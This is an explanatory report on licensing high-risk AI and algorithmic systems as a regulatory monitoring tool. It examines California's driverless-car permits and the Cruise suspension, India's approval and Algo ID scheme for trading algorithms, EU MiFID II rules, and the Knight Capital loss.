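# Licensing the Use of High-Risk AI Systems as a Way to Monitor Them

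## What a licence to use an AI system is, and what it can tell a regulator

Licensing of artificial intelligence (AI) makes it unlawful to use certain AI systems until a public authority approves their use. The authority can attach conditions to its approval or withdraw it. Governments have long licensed vaccines and nuclear reactors, and several now do something similar with AI. California issues permits for driverless cars, the United States reviews many AI medical devices before sale, and China vets chatbots before the public may use them.

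Supporters mostly defend licensing as a way to keep dangerous systems off the market, but it also gives regulators information. Unless companies are required to disclose their AI systems, a regulator may not know which ones are running, where, for whom and with what effects. That knowledge is the regulator's *visibility*. A company must describe its system to get a licence and continue answering questions to keep it. How much the regulator learns depends on what it asks, who writes the answers and whether anybody checks them.

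### A ban with exceptions

Statutes use the word "licence" loosely. The definition of "license" in the U.S. Code (2020) covers permits, certificates, approvals, charters and even registrations. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit more narrowly, as an agency's permission to do something that a statute otherwise prohibits. A permit can have any name, but under this definition the agency must have legal authority to give it and some discretion to refuse it, and a court must be able to review the decision.

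Biber and Ruhl also distinguish general permits from specific ones. An agency issues a general permit in advance for a whole class of activity, and anyone who fits the class may go ahead unless the agency objects. When a specific permit is required, the activity is unlawful until the agency reviews and approves an individual application. Nearly all proposals to license AI involve specific permits.

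The ban changes who has to prove what. Under ordinary law, a bank may run a lending model until a regulator or a court shows that the model broke a rule. The regulator must first find out that the model exists and then get the evidence from the bank. Under a licence, the bank has to make its case before it can use the model. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) treats this reversal as the main benefit of licensing. Missing evidence and delay now count against the bank, since a regulator who can't follow the application can ask for a better one and wait. All of this presumes that the law sets a standard for the applicant to meet; without one, the applicant only has to submit paperwork.

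### Where the idea came from

The American lawyer Andrew Tutt outlined a licensing agency for algorithms in a 2016 blog post and developed the idea in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which models the agency on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Tutt's agency would leave most software alone. It would classify algorithms by how far people can predict and explain their behaviour, set performance standards, and in some cases require companies to publish information. Its strongest power would be to require approval before complex algorithms are deployed in dangerous applications. Deployment means putting a system to real use by selling it, offering it as a service or running it in one's own operations. The agency could limit its approval to certain uses. For example, it might approve a cruise-control algorithm for highways only, and using it anywhere else could then be punishable by law.

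Tutt argues that machine-learning systems fail in ways that are hard to foresee or trace afterwards, so lawsuits come too late and often can't settle who was at fault. The supporting evidence is historical. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing it for toxicity. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale.

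The article's second example is more relevant to monitoring. In 1960 a manufacturer applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. The FDA delayed the application for about a year, during which evidence emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. But the manufacturer had already distributed tens of thousands of doses, because the law let doctors try unapproved drugs on patients as long as they called it an experiment. The FDA stopped the sale but had no oversight of the drug already in use. A licence for AI that exempts pilots and trials would likewise leave the regulator without oversight of the systems used in them.

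Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), an expert body that the federal government had set up the year before, arrived at licensing differently, by sorting algorithmic systems into five levels according to how likely and how severe the harm from them could be. Level 1 systems need no special rules. At Level 2, the operator might have to publish a risk assessment and give information to supervisors. The commission thought licensing might be justified at Level 3, where systems have "regular or significant" potential for harm. For Level 4 it added the option of a live interface through which a supervisor could watch the system at any time, and for Level 5 it recommended a partial or complete ban. Fortune (2019) gave personalised pricing as an example of a system that might need a licence, which suggests the scheme could have covered even ordinary commercial systems.

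The two proposals differ on who should do the licensing. Tutt wanted one central agency, partly because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft. The German commission preferred to leave licensing to the existing authority in each sector, with help from a national centre of expertise. A transport regulator has expertise in roads, but if a developer also sells the same system to hospitals, the regulator will see only how it is used on roads.

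### Disclosure, registration, audit and self-certification

Other legal tools also produce information about AI, and people often confuse them with licensing. The fullest comparison is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford study in which Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt whether US agencies could run any of these tools well.

*Disclosure* sends information to the public. A US executive order, for instance, requires federal agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use. Each agency writes its own inventory, and Customs and Border Protection left a heavily used face-recognition system out of its own.

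*Registration* requires people to give the government information but not to get its approval. For example, anyone who agrees to act in the United States as the agent of a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days. The department learns that the agent exists without assessing whether the agent is fit for the role.

An *audit* checks a system, or a company's claims about it, against some standard. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias, with results broken down by sex and by race or ethnicity. In *self-certification*, the company vouches for itself. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have the top executives of dominant online platforms certify each year that their company complies with a list of duties.

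Unlike these tools, a licence requires an official's approval before the system runs. A scheme's name can be misleading in practice. American pesticide "registration" is really a licence, since the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. Some general permits, by contrast, require only a notice of intent, as a Jotwell review of Biber and Ruhl's work points out, so they work like registration. A licensing scheme can also include the other tools. The Warren–Graham bill makes yearly self-certification part of a licence, and an authority that grants licences on the basis of such statements learns only what the company chose to assert. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of this sort of "check-box certification". Whether a scheme is really a licence usually depends on whether the authority can refuse permission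 before the system goes into use and withdraw it later.

### What the licence covers, and who holds it

A licence can attach to an organisation, a system or a particular use. The Warren–Graham bill would license organisations, requiring platforms above a certain size to get permission to operate. A regulator learns about management and compliance staff from that sort of licence, but perhaps very little about any one model. A vaccine licence attaches to the product, as a licence for an AI system would. Tutt's example of cruise control approved only for highways illustrates a licence for a use. This kind gives the regulator the most specific information, because using the same software in city traffic would need a new decision, but it also requires the most applications.

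What a regulator can learn from a licence also depends on who holds it. The holder may be the *developer*, the organisation that builds the model or system, or the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it in its own work, such as a hospital, bank or police force. It may also be the individual user, as with the gun licences of some US states, which can require a safety course and a background check. The developer knows the training data and the test results but may have little idea what customers do with the product. Tutt notes that buyers can copy and modify code and put it to uses its author never imagined. The deployer sees those uses and some of their consequences, but often can't explain why the system behaves as it does. An individual user knows only a few cases. A regulator that licenses only one of these groups will need another way to get the information the others have.

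Laws and proposals generally require licences only for *high-risk* systems, a term with two meanings. A system may be called high-risk because of the field it is used in, such as policing, hiring, credit or medicine, or because of what its model can do, whoever uses it. Proposals to license *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, rely on the second meaning.

Under the first meaning, regulators must decide which software counts as AI. Guha and colleagues give the example of tools that already help doctors make decisions, some of which are AI under one definition but not another. Under the second, regulators need a measure of capability, and the available ones are rough. Proposals have used the number of a model's parameters, the amount of computation used to train it, and an SAT score of 1300. Smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, so such thresholds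 quickly go out of date. Licensing by field shows a regulator where AI is used, for example in a country's hospitals, while licensing by capability produces a short list of powerful models without showing where they are used.

### Six channels of information

A regulator can get information from a licensing scheme in six ways. Some rely on the application, and others on *licence conditions*, the duties a holder must meet to keep the licence.

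| Channel | What the regulator learns | When | Who controls the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application file | The system's purpose, design, test results and safeguards | Before use begins | The applicant, within the regulator's form |
| Periodic reports | Amount of use, performance, complaints | At fixed intervals | The holder |
| Activity logs | What the system received, decided and did | As it runs, though regulators mostly read logs later | The holder, unless the conditions fix what the log must record |
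| Incident reports | Harm and near misses | After the event | The holder, who first judges whether the event counts |
| Inspection | Whether the records match the facts | When the regulator chooses | The regulator |
| Renewal or re-approval | Whether the original case still holds | At expiry, or after a change | The holder writes the new file; the regulator can widen the questions |

Of these, the application file gives a regulator the most information. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States submits its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label to the FDA, which may also inspect the manufacturer. Biber and Ruhl observe that an agency can combine the information in its applications to see how widespread an activity is and where its effects fall, which no single applicant could tell it.

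But a file can only contain what somebody knew before launch, which is not much for rare harms. One of Tutt's sample standards would require a self-driving system to show, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Suppose that fatal accidents occur independently and at a constant rate. The chance of seeing none in *n* million miles, at exactly that rate, is e^(−0.0113*n*), which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 265. The applicant would therefore need about 265 million miles without a fatal accident, and more if there were any. Covering that distance would take a large fleet in regular service, which the applicant cannot run without the licence. Meeting Tutt's companion limit of 80 injuries per 100 million miles would take only about 3.7 million miles without an injury. An application can therefore offer decent evidence on common harms, but it has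 to rely on simulation and argument for rare ones until the system is in use.

Periodic reports fill part of that gap. The most useful information in them is often routine, such as how many times the system ran. Without that number, the regulator can't tell whether twelve errors came from a thousand decisions or ten million. The regulator can choose what the reports must cover, but the licence holder counts the errors, and a holder with some freedom to decide what counts as an error will probably use it to report fewer.

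An *activity log* is harder to distort, since the system writes it automatically. The Data Ethics Commission wanted operators of sensitive applications to log each run of any software that might cause lasting harm. It conceded that the rules on how detailed these records should be, and how long operators should keep them, still needed work. A log's usefulness depends on those rules. The commission's live interface would go further, because the supervisor could look without waiting for the holder to hand anything over. However, even a perfect log covers only the system's output, so a regulator could learn from it that a lending model refused someone but not whether that person would have repaid.

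*Incident reports* cover the consequences, when someone notices them. US makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. For AI, such reports should work best where the harm is visible and sudden, as in a road crash. They are much less suited to discrimination. Tutt describes a hiring algorithm that turns down too many applicants from one group, and thinks it could be nearly impossible to say whether the cause is a bug, the training data or chance. The employer may never realise there is an incident to report. When reports do arrive, the regulator has to know which of them concern the same system. Guha and colleagues see this as a good reason for registration, and a licence number would identify the system equally well.

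Inspection is the only channel in which the regulator chooses what to examine. Without it, the regulator relies mostly on the licence holder's own account. The FDA, for example, routinely audits clinical trials to confirm the findings in companies' applications. An inspector sees only a sample of the records, but the prospect of a visit gives the holder a reason to keep the rest accurate.

That leaves renewal and *re-approval*, a fresh decision after a licensed system has changed. Biber and Ruhl note that renewing a permit is usually much easier than getting the first one, because the holder has already collected most of the information. This lowers the holder's costs, but the regulator learns less unless it asks for evidence from actual use instead of accepting the old information again. Re-approval has a different weakness for AI. Guha and colleagues point out that further training, better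 prompts or a connection to other software can substantially improve a model after release, so a system may go beyond what its licence covers without any new product launch. The licence has to define which changes require re-approval, and the holder will usually be the first to know that one has happened.

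## Driverless cars in California: permits, crash reports and the Cruise suspension

California has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads since 2014, and run them with nobody at the wheel since 2018. Two agencies issue the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers as a service. The scheme had one serious failure, in 2023, and underwent a thorough rewrite in 2026.

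### Permits for the road and permits for passengers

The DMV issues permits in three stages. The first permit lets a company test its cars with a trained driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to prove that it could pay $5 million in damages and to identify every test car by number plate, vehicle identification number and software version. The second permit allows testing without a driver, though the company still can't charge for rides. To run a commercial service, it needs the third, a deployment permit. By June 2026, thirty-six companies held a permit to test with a driver, six had received one to test without, and three had received a deployment permit for driverless cars, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*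 (2026).

Since April 2026, a company has had to drive a set distance before moving to the next permit stage. An ordinary car needs 50,000 miles with a test driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 without one before driverless deployment. These miles should expose a system that can't handle everyday traffic, but they are far fewer than the about 265 million that Tutt's standard for fatal accidents would require. Even Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the California market, drove only 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

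The core of the application is a *safety case*, the company's structured argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* calls for a "comprehensive description" of this argument, signed under penalty of perjury, and lets the department consult outside experts. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department decided not to demand all the underlying evidence, which it thought could be "highly technical and voluminous". Officials therefore judge the company's account of its tests and have to request any further evidence they want.

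Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits never expire. The DMV therefore receives no renewal applications for deployment and relies on companies having to seek new approval for certain changes. A company needs this approval before it takes its cars to a new area or type of road, changes their hours, adds a vehicle model or raises their top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Software updates are not listed as such, so a new version could drive quite differently on the same streets, at the same speeds and hours, without requiring a new application.

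Carrying passengers requires a permit from the CPUC as well. Mondaq's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* compares the agency's four programmes: a pilot and a deployment programme for cars with a safety driver, and one of each for cars without. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, only the deployment programmes allow fares, and companies in them must also hold the DMV's deployment permit. Applicants for driverless service also submit a plan for keeping passengers safe.

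The CPUC mostly collects data about the service. When it created the paid programmes, it required quarterly reports that include aggregated, anonymised data on where trips begin and end (CPUC, 2020). A November 2024 decision also requires companies to report any collision within one day, to the CPUC and the federal road safety regulator at the same time (CPUC, 2024). Companies must also file trip-level reports on incidents without a collision, including traffic citations and cars that stop in the road.

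### The Cruise crash

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed General Motors' subsidiary Cruise to run a commercial driverless service in San Francisco around the clock. Within days Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles could suspend or revoke a permit, but its rules included no milder measure, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

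At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets and left the scene. The pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

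Cruise representatives met officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video from the car's cameras. According to the order, the video ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell the officials that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, which the order does not name, and asked Cruise for the rest of the footage. It received the footage on 13 October, eleven days after the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later reported that staff had relied on the full video to show what happened and had not told the officials about the second movement. The firm found that a poor internet connection had probably kept the officials from seeing all of the video.

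On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It gave two grounds for suspending the deployment permit: the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles were unsafe around an injured pedestrian, and the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote that the omission had hindered its ability to "effectively and timely evaluate" the cars. The suspension had "no set time", according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023); Cruise would have to show that it had corrected the faults.

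The fines came later, and the larger ones were federal. In June 2024 the CPUC approved a penalty of $112,500 against Cruise for withholding information about the crash. In September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, fined Cruise $1.5 million because its crash reports had left out the dragging. In November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than these fines, which totaled about $2.1 million. It never regained permission to run its cars without a human driver, and in December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

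### Which facts came through the licence

Under the permit, the DMV got a meeting within a day, the full video once it knew to ask for it, and the power to take the cars off the road. But it learned the most important fact, that the car had done more than brake and stop, from another agency. Without that agency, the DMV might not have found out.

The reporting rules of the time, which dated from 2018, would not have filled the gap, because they gave companies the fewest duties for the cars that served the public. Companies had to report crashes involving cars under a testing permit but not those involving deployed cars, although the California State Assembly paper notes that they reported these anyway.

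Cars that stalled in traffic were another gap in the DMV's monitoring, since it learned of them only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport authority knew more because people called the emergency number about stopped cars. In January 2023 it listed a series of these calls in a letter to the CPUC. The authority thought its count was probably a fraction of the total, since most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around.

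An earlier case went better. In October 2021 a test car belonging to the Chinese-American company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The company reported the crash and the DMV quickly withdrew its permit. A federal investigation found that tiny rounding errors had made the software miscalculate the car's position and shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The state learned through licensing that something had gone wrong, and another regulator worked out why.

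### What disengagement counts measure

California's best-known data on self-driving cars came from *disengagement reports*. Every company with a testing permit told the DMV each year how many miles its cars had driven themselves and how often self-driving had ended because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a figure that looks like a safety score.

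Disengagement counts are a poor measure of safety because they depend heavily on when the person in the driver's seat decides to take over. Suppose two companies with equally good software each test it for 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and records 100 disengagements. The second tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and records ten. The second company appears ten times better, although it has taken more risks. Publishing the figures therefore gives every company a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer.

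The choice of roads distorts the comparison too, since a quiet suburb will produce fewer takeovers than the centre of San Francisco. The reports also covered only testing, so when a company moved its most reliable cars into commercial service, their miles were no longer included in its figures. The counts might still have shown whether a company was improving if it kept its routes and instructions the same, but the public could not easily check whether it had.

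The DMV abolished disengagement reports in 2026, saying that they gave no "meaningful safety insights" and mixed routine or precautionary takeovers with real failures. Companies must instead report each time a test driver takes over because of a *system failure*, a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. They must report the takeover even if a simulation suggests that the car would have been fine.

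The new measure should produce less irrelevant information, but it should also leave out some that would be useful. If software in perfect working order misjudges a cyclist and the test driver brakes in time, this may count as a malfunction because the definition includes "degraded" performance, but the company makes the initial decision. The California DMV adopted the measure after commenters argued that it would avoid burdensome overreporting. Comparisons between companies will probably remain unreliable until somebody outside them checks how they classify takeovers.

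Another new measure leaves much less to judgement. During testing, companies must report every time a car brakes hard on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows at over 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour). Sudden braking matters because other drivers run into the back of the car. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. But the rule doesn't cover slower city streets, and companies no longer have to report hard braking once the car goes into commercial service.

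### The 2026 rules

The DMV published its proposed rules in April 2025, revised them twice after public comment, and adopted them on 28 April 2026. They are now in force. Monthly reporting for test cars began 120 days later, in late August, and July to September was the first full quarter for deployed ones. The CPUC's requirements still apply alongside them, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out. The DMV now receives the following:

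| Data | Cars in testing | Cars in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | On the deadlines of the federal crash-reporting order | The same |
| Miles driven autonomously | Monthly, by about the 15th of the next month | Quarterly |
| System failures after which a human took over | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for cars that rely on a human as backup |
| Cars immobilised in a traffic lane | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly |
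| Hard braking | Monthly, by the 30th of the next month | Not required |
| Police notices of a traffic violation | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent | The same |
| Safety defects | No separate report | On the day the company tells the federal regulator |

Companies must now report crashes involving deployed cars, and would still have to if the federal government cancelled its own reporting order. The mileage figures now make it possible to calculate crash rates. The DMV can also formally request information about an incident, including one it learns of from another agency, a member of the public or a post online, and can suspend a company that doesn't answer. In effect, the department has accepted that outsiders will often know about incidents first, and has given itself a way to follow up on what they say.

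Some of the gaps from 2023 remain. Every car must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. In the Cruise case, the crucial movement came after the collision, so this rule would not have required a recording of it. The DMV could now demand the rest of the video, but it would still have to suspect that there was more.

The definition of an immobilised car may also exclude many stoppages. It covers a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs somebody to retrieve it or drive it away. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Yet the California State Assembly paper says that the cars eventually completed their trips.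 A car that blocks a lane for half an hour and then drives off by itself seems not to count, although the CPUC's reports on stoppages might include it.

Police notices have a similar weakness. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, though the notice carries no set penalty. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the DMV relies on the company to pass it on. If there was no stop, the officer sends the DMV a copy directly, which seems better for both situations.

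The bigger change is in the sanctions. Besides suspending or revoking a permit, the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, bar its cars from driving in certain areas, on certain types of road or in bad weather, limit their hours, or require a human in the car again. These restrictions also give the DMV information, because a company must submit data showing how it fixed the problem before the DMV will lift one.

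The DMV used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026, barring its cars from every freeway in the state as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. The restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused its freeway service in other states.

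Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to either suspend Waymo's whole service, which provided more than a million trips a month, or negotiate as it had with Cruise. Before 2026 it had taken formal action against only two companies. A regulator that can impose a small penalty is more likely to act on what it learns, so it has more reason to look for problems. But the new reports may not have helped the DMV learn about this incident. Driving into a construction zone without hitting anything or getting stuck fits none of the routine categories in the table, unless a police officer writes a notice. The Highway 280 incident became widely known because another driver filmed it.

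### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

California's DMV holds the manufacturer responsible both for the system and for the people who support it remotely. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates these responsibilities. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself only if a company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, takes responsibility for how it drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. One company can do both jobs, but the regulator can still ask about the software and the control room separately. Questions about the control room would have been relevant to the San Francisco power cut, when unanswered phone calls were part of the problem.

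The act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the regulator false safety information or withhold information it requires. Senior managers can be liable too, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. In California, the DMV can suspend a company's permit for misleading it. Companies sign their applications under penalty of perjury, but that did not cover the incomplete video Cruise showed at a meeting, and the criminal case against Cruise rested on a report to the federal regulator. A British company in the same position would risk prosecution under the licensing law itself, if the regulator had required the information and somebody discovered the omission.

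Britain has not yet implemented the full scheme. In June 2025 the government said it would do so in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward small commercial pilots, under a separate passenger permit, to spring 2026.

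## Trading algorithms: approval in advance and an identifier on every order

A trading algorithm can buy shares on an exchange only by sending it orders, which the exchange records, whereas a driverless car can break a rule on a street where no official is watching. India's licensing scheme relies on these records of orders. An exchange must approve most of the algorithms that companies offer to ordinary investors, and each order then includes a code for the algorithm that produced it.

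Many of these algorithms are not AI. India's National Stock Exchange, or NSE, applies its rules to any software that generates orders automatically under preset conditions, such as a program that buys a share whenever its price falls below 100 rupees. The European Union's definition is similarly broad. It covers almost any trading in which a computer decides some part of an order, unless the computer only chooses where to send the order or processes the trade afterwards, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). The rules are relevant to AI because they show that regulators can trace a machine's individual actions to an approved system, as some researchers propose to do for AI agents.

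### Who needs approval in India

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, has required identifiers on algorithmic orders since 2012, according to a later circular that TaxGuru reproduces. Institutions did most of this trading, but as more individual investors wanted to automate theirs, SEBI issued a new framework for them, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025). It covers orders that reach a broker through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one program send instructions to another.

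The broker must get the exchange's approval for each algorithm, and again for any change, even if another company wrote the software. The exchange must test the algorithms and monitor their orders. SEBI doesn't regulate the companies that sell algorithms to investors, but they must be on an exchange's approved list, and they legally act as the broker's agents. The broker is therefore responsible for software it didn't write, which gives it a reason to check the seller carefully.

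Investors who write their own programs need approval only if they send more than 10 orders a second on an exchange. The broker Zerodha compares the categories in Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025):

| Who supplies the algorithm | Exchange approval | Identifier on its orders |
|---|---|---|
| The broker | Always | Unique to the algorithm |
| An outside provider | Always | Unique, and the same at every broker |
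| The investor, above 10 orders a second | Required | Unique to the algorithm |
| The investor, at 10 orders a second or fewer | Not required | Generic |

The last row is a large exemption. NSE's normal share-trading session lasts six and a quarter hours, so at 10 orders a second an unapproved program could send 225,000 orders a day, though Zerodha's own limit in 2025 was 3,000 a day. The investor must connect from a fixed internet address, with a key that the broker issues, so the authorities can find out whose program it was, but they don't learn how it works. One Zerodha customer asked in 2025 how to connect an AI agent that would place orders. If the customer built the agent and it traded slowly enough, it would need no approval, and its orders would have the same generic tag as those of a simple script.

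### Algorithms with undisclosed logic

SEBI calls an algorithm a *white box* if its users can see and reproduce its logic, and a *black box* if they can't. Even a simple rule is therefore a black box if the seller keeps it secret, and so is a machine-learning model that its own developer can't explain.

The provider of a black box must register with SEBI as a research analyst, a category meant for people who publish investment research. It must also write a detailed research report on each algorithm and confirm to the exchange that the report exists. The circular doesn't require the provider to submit the report, so the exchange may have only the confirmation. The registration is probably more useful, because it gives SEBI direct authority over a company that SEBI would otherwise leave to the exchanges.

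If the logic of a black-box algorithm changes, the provider must register it as a new algorithm, with a new report. California has no such rule for the software in driverless cars. But the Indian rule suits fixed instructions better than machine learning. A model that retrains overnight on the latest prices may trade differently in the morning even if nobody has edited its code. SEBI's circular doesn't mention retraining and leaves the exchanges to decide when an algorithm needs re-approval.

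### From the customer to the audit trail

Suppose an investor subscribes to a provider's algorithm that buys a share after its price has risen three days in a row. The exchange has already approved the algorithm and given it an identification number, the Algo ID. The algorithm must run on the broker's own servers, according to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). On the third day it produces an order, which the broker's system checks against its risk limits. The order must state a price, because NSE bars algorithms from placing market orders, which trade at whatever price is available.

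Besides the Algo ID, the order includes a 13-digit code. Under NSE's *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025), the first twelve digits of an order like this one are all 4, which shows that it came through a retail API. The last is 0, 2 or 4, which marks it as algorithmic. NSE's computers compare the last digit with the Algo ID before the order can trade. Since August 2025, under NSE's *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025), they have rejected any order marked as algorithmic that has no ID and any order marked as manual that has one.

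When an order passes and enters the market, the exchange records its tag. Exchanges must include these tags in the surveillance data they share with SEBI, a duty that NSE's *Unique Identifier for Algorithms* (2018) passed on to brokers. An official who notices a suspicious burst of orders can look up the algorithm and the broker that sent them. Since a provider's algorithm has the same ID at every broker, the official can also add up its orders across all the brokers that offer it, which no single broker could do. If the algorithm is malfunctioning, the exchange can block that ID without blocking the broker's other customers.

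NSE's automatic check finds labels that contradict each other, but not false labels that agree with each other. If a broker sent an algorithm's order through a dealer's terminal, marked it as manual and left out the ID, the order would pass. SEBI relies on inspections to establish whether brokers can tell algorithmic orders from manual ones. The check also can't show that the code now running is the code the exchange approved.

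### Delays, costs and penalties

SEBI planned to start the framework in August 2025 but postponed it to October. Most brokers still weren't ready, so SEBI (2025) set interim deadlines for registering and testing their products. Brokers that missed these deadlines could not take on new retail customers for API trading from 5 January 2026. The full rules have applied to every broker since 1 April 2026.

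Evidence on how burdensome the rules are comes mostly from brokers and their customers, and it is mixed. Zerodha cut the price of its market-data API from 2,000 rupees a month to 500, explaining that clear rules had made the product less risky to offer. But some of its customers complained that their internet providers wouldn't sell them a fixed IP address. They needed one because, as Matti told users in *Preparing to comply with SEBI's retail algo rules*, Zerodha would reject API orders from any unregistered address from April 2026. Another customer objected to showing a privately developed strategy to the exchange. Zerodha replied that institutions already did this and that NSE had to keep the details confidential.

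The exemption for self-written programs seems to have attracted people it wasn't meant for. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NSE warned brokers and providers not to classify ordinary investors as "tech-savvy". Investors in that category can run programs on their own computers, and they don't need approval if they stay under the threshold. Brokers must now get a signed statement from each of them confirming that they qualify. A broker that doesn't may have to pay 5,000 rupees (about $55) per client, up to 100,000 rupees, so the penalty stops rising after twenty clients.

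Fines for untagged orders are also low. NSE's *Unique Identifier for Algorithms* (2019) set them at 10,000 rupees a day. The rival exchange BSE now charges between 20,000 and 100,000 rupees a day, depending on the number of violations, according to a summary of its notice, *Revised LocationID and Algo Identifier* (2025). Singh (2026), in *SEBI levies penalty on Share India Securities for Non-Tagging of Unique Identifier*, reported that the broker disclosed a fine of 120,000 rupees, about $1,300, in April 2026 for leaving identifiers off some orders. NSE imposed the fine, although the headline names SEBI. The broker called the lapse an operational error with no material effect on its business. Penalties of this size probably work on careless brokers that want to comply, but they wouldn't deter one that profits from hiding an algorithm.

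### The European Union's authorised firms

The EU licenses the trading firm and lets it approve its own algorithms. The main rule, Article 17 of the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), has applied since 2018. It is among the directive's authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms, and it requires them to test and monitor their trading systems. A firm that trades by algorithm must also notify its home supervisor and the supervisor of each trading venue where it does so as a member or participant, but this notice is only a registration.

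The supervisor can then ask for descriptions of the firm's strategies, either regularly or whenever it wants one. A technical standard known as RTS 6 requires someone inside the firm, chosen by senior management, to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update.

European trading records also identify algorithms. Firms normally report completed trades to their supervisor by the end of the next working day, with codes for any algorithm that made the investment decision or carried out the trade. Trading venues keep similar data on all orders, including those that never led to a trade, for at least five years. But each firm makes up its own codes. If two firms rent the same software, it will probably appear under two codes, so a European supervisor will find it harder than an Indian one to see what the software is doing across the market.

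RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), also requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it uses. Under the chapter on *General organisational requirements*, compliance staff must either be able to operate this function themselves or have constant access to the people who control it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

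Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to an order the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued the following year, a technician had copied new code onto only seven of the eight servers that routed customers' orders, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

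When orders containing that signal reached the eighth server, the old function began sending orders. It no longer had a working count of completed trades, so it did not stop when customer orders were filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's router sent more than 4 million orders and traded 397 million shares. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers began running the old function too. Within days, Knight needed a $400 million rescue. The SEC fined it $12 million, under 3% of the loss.

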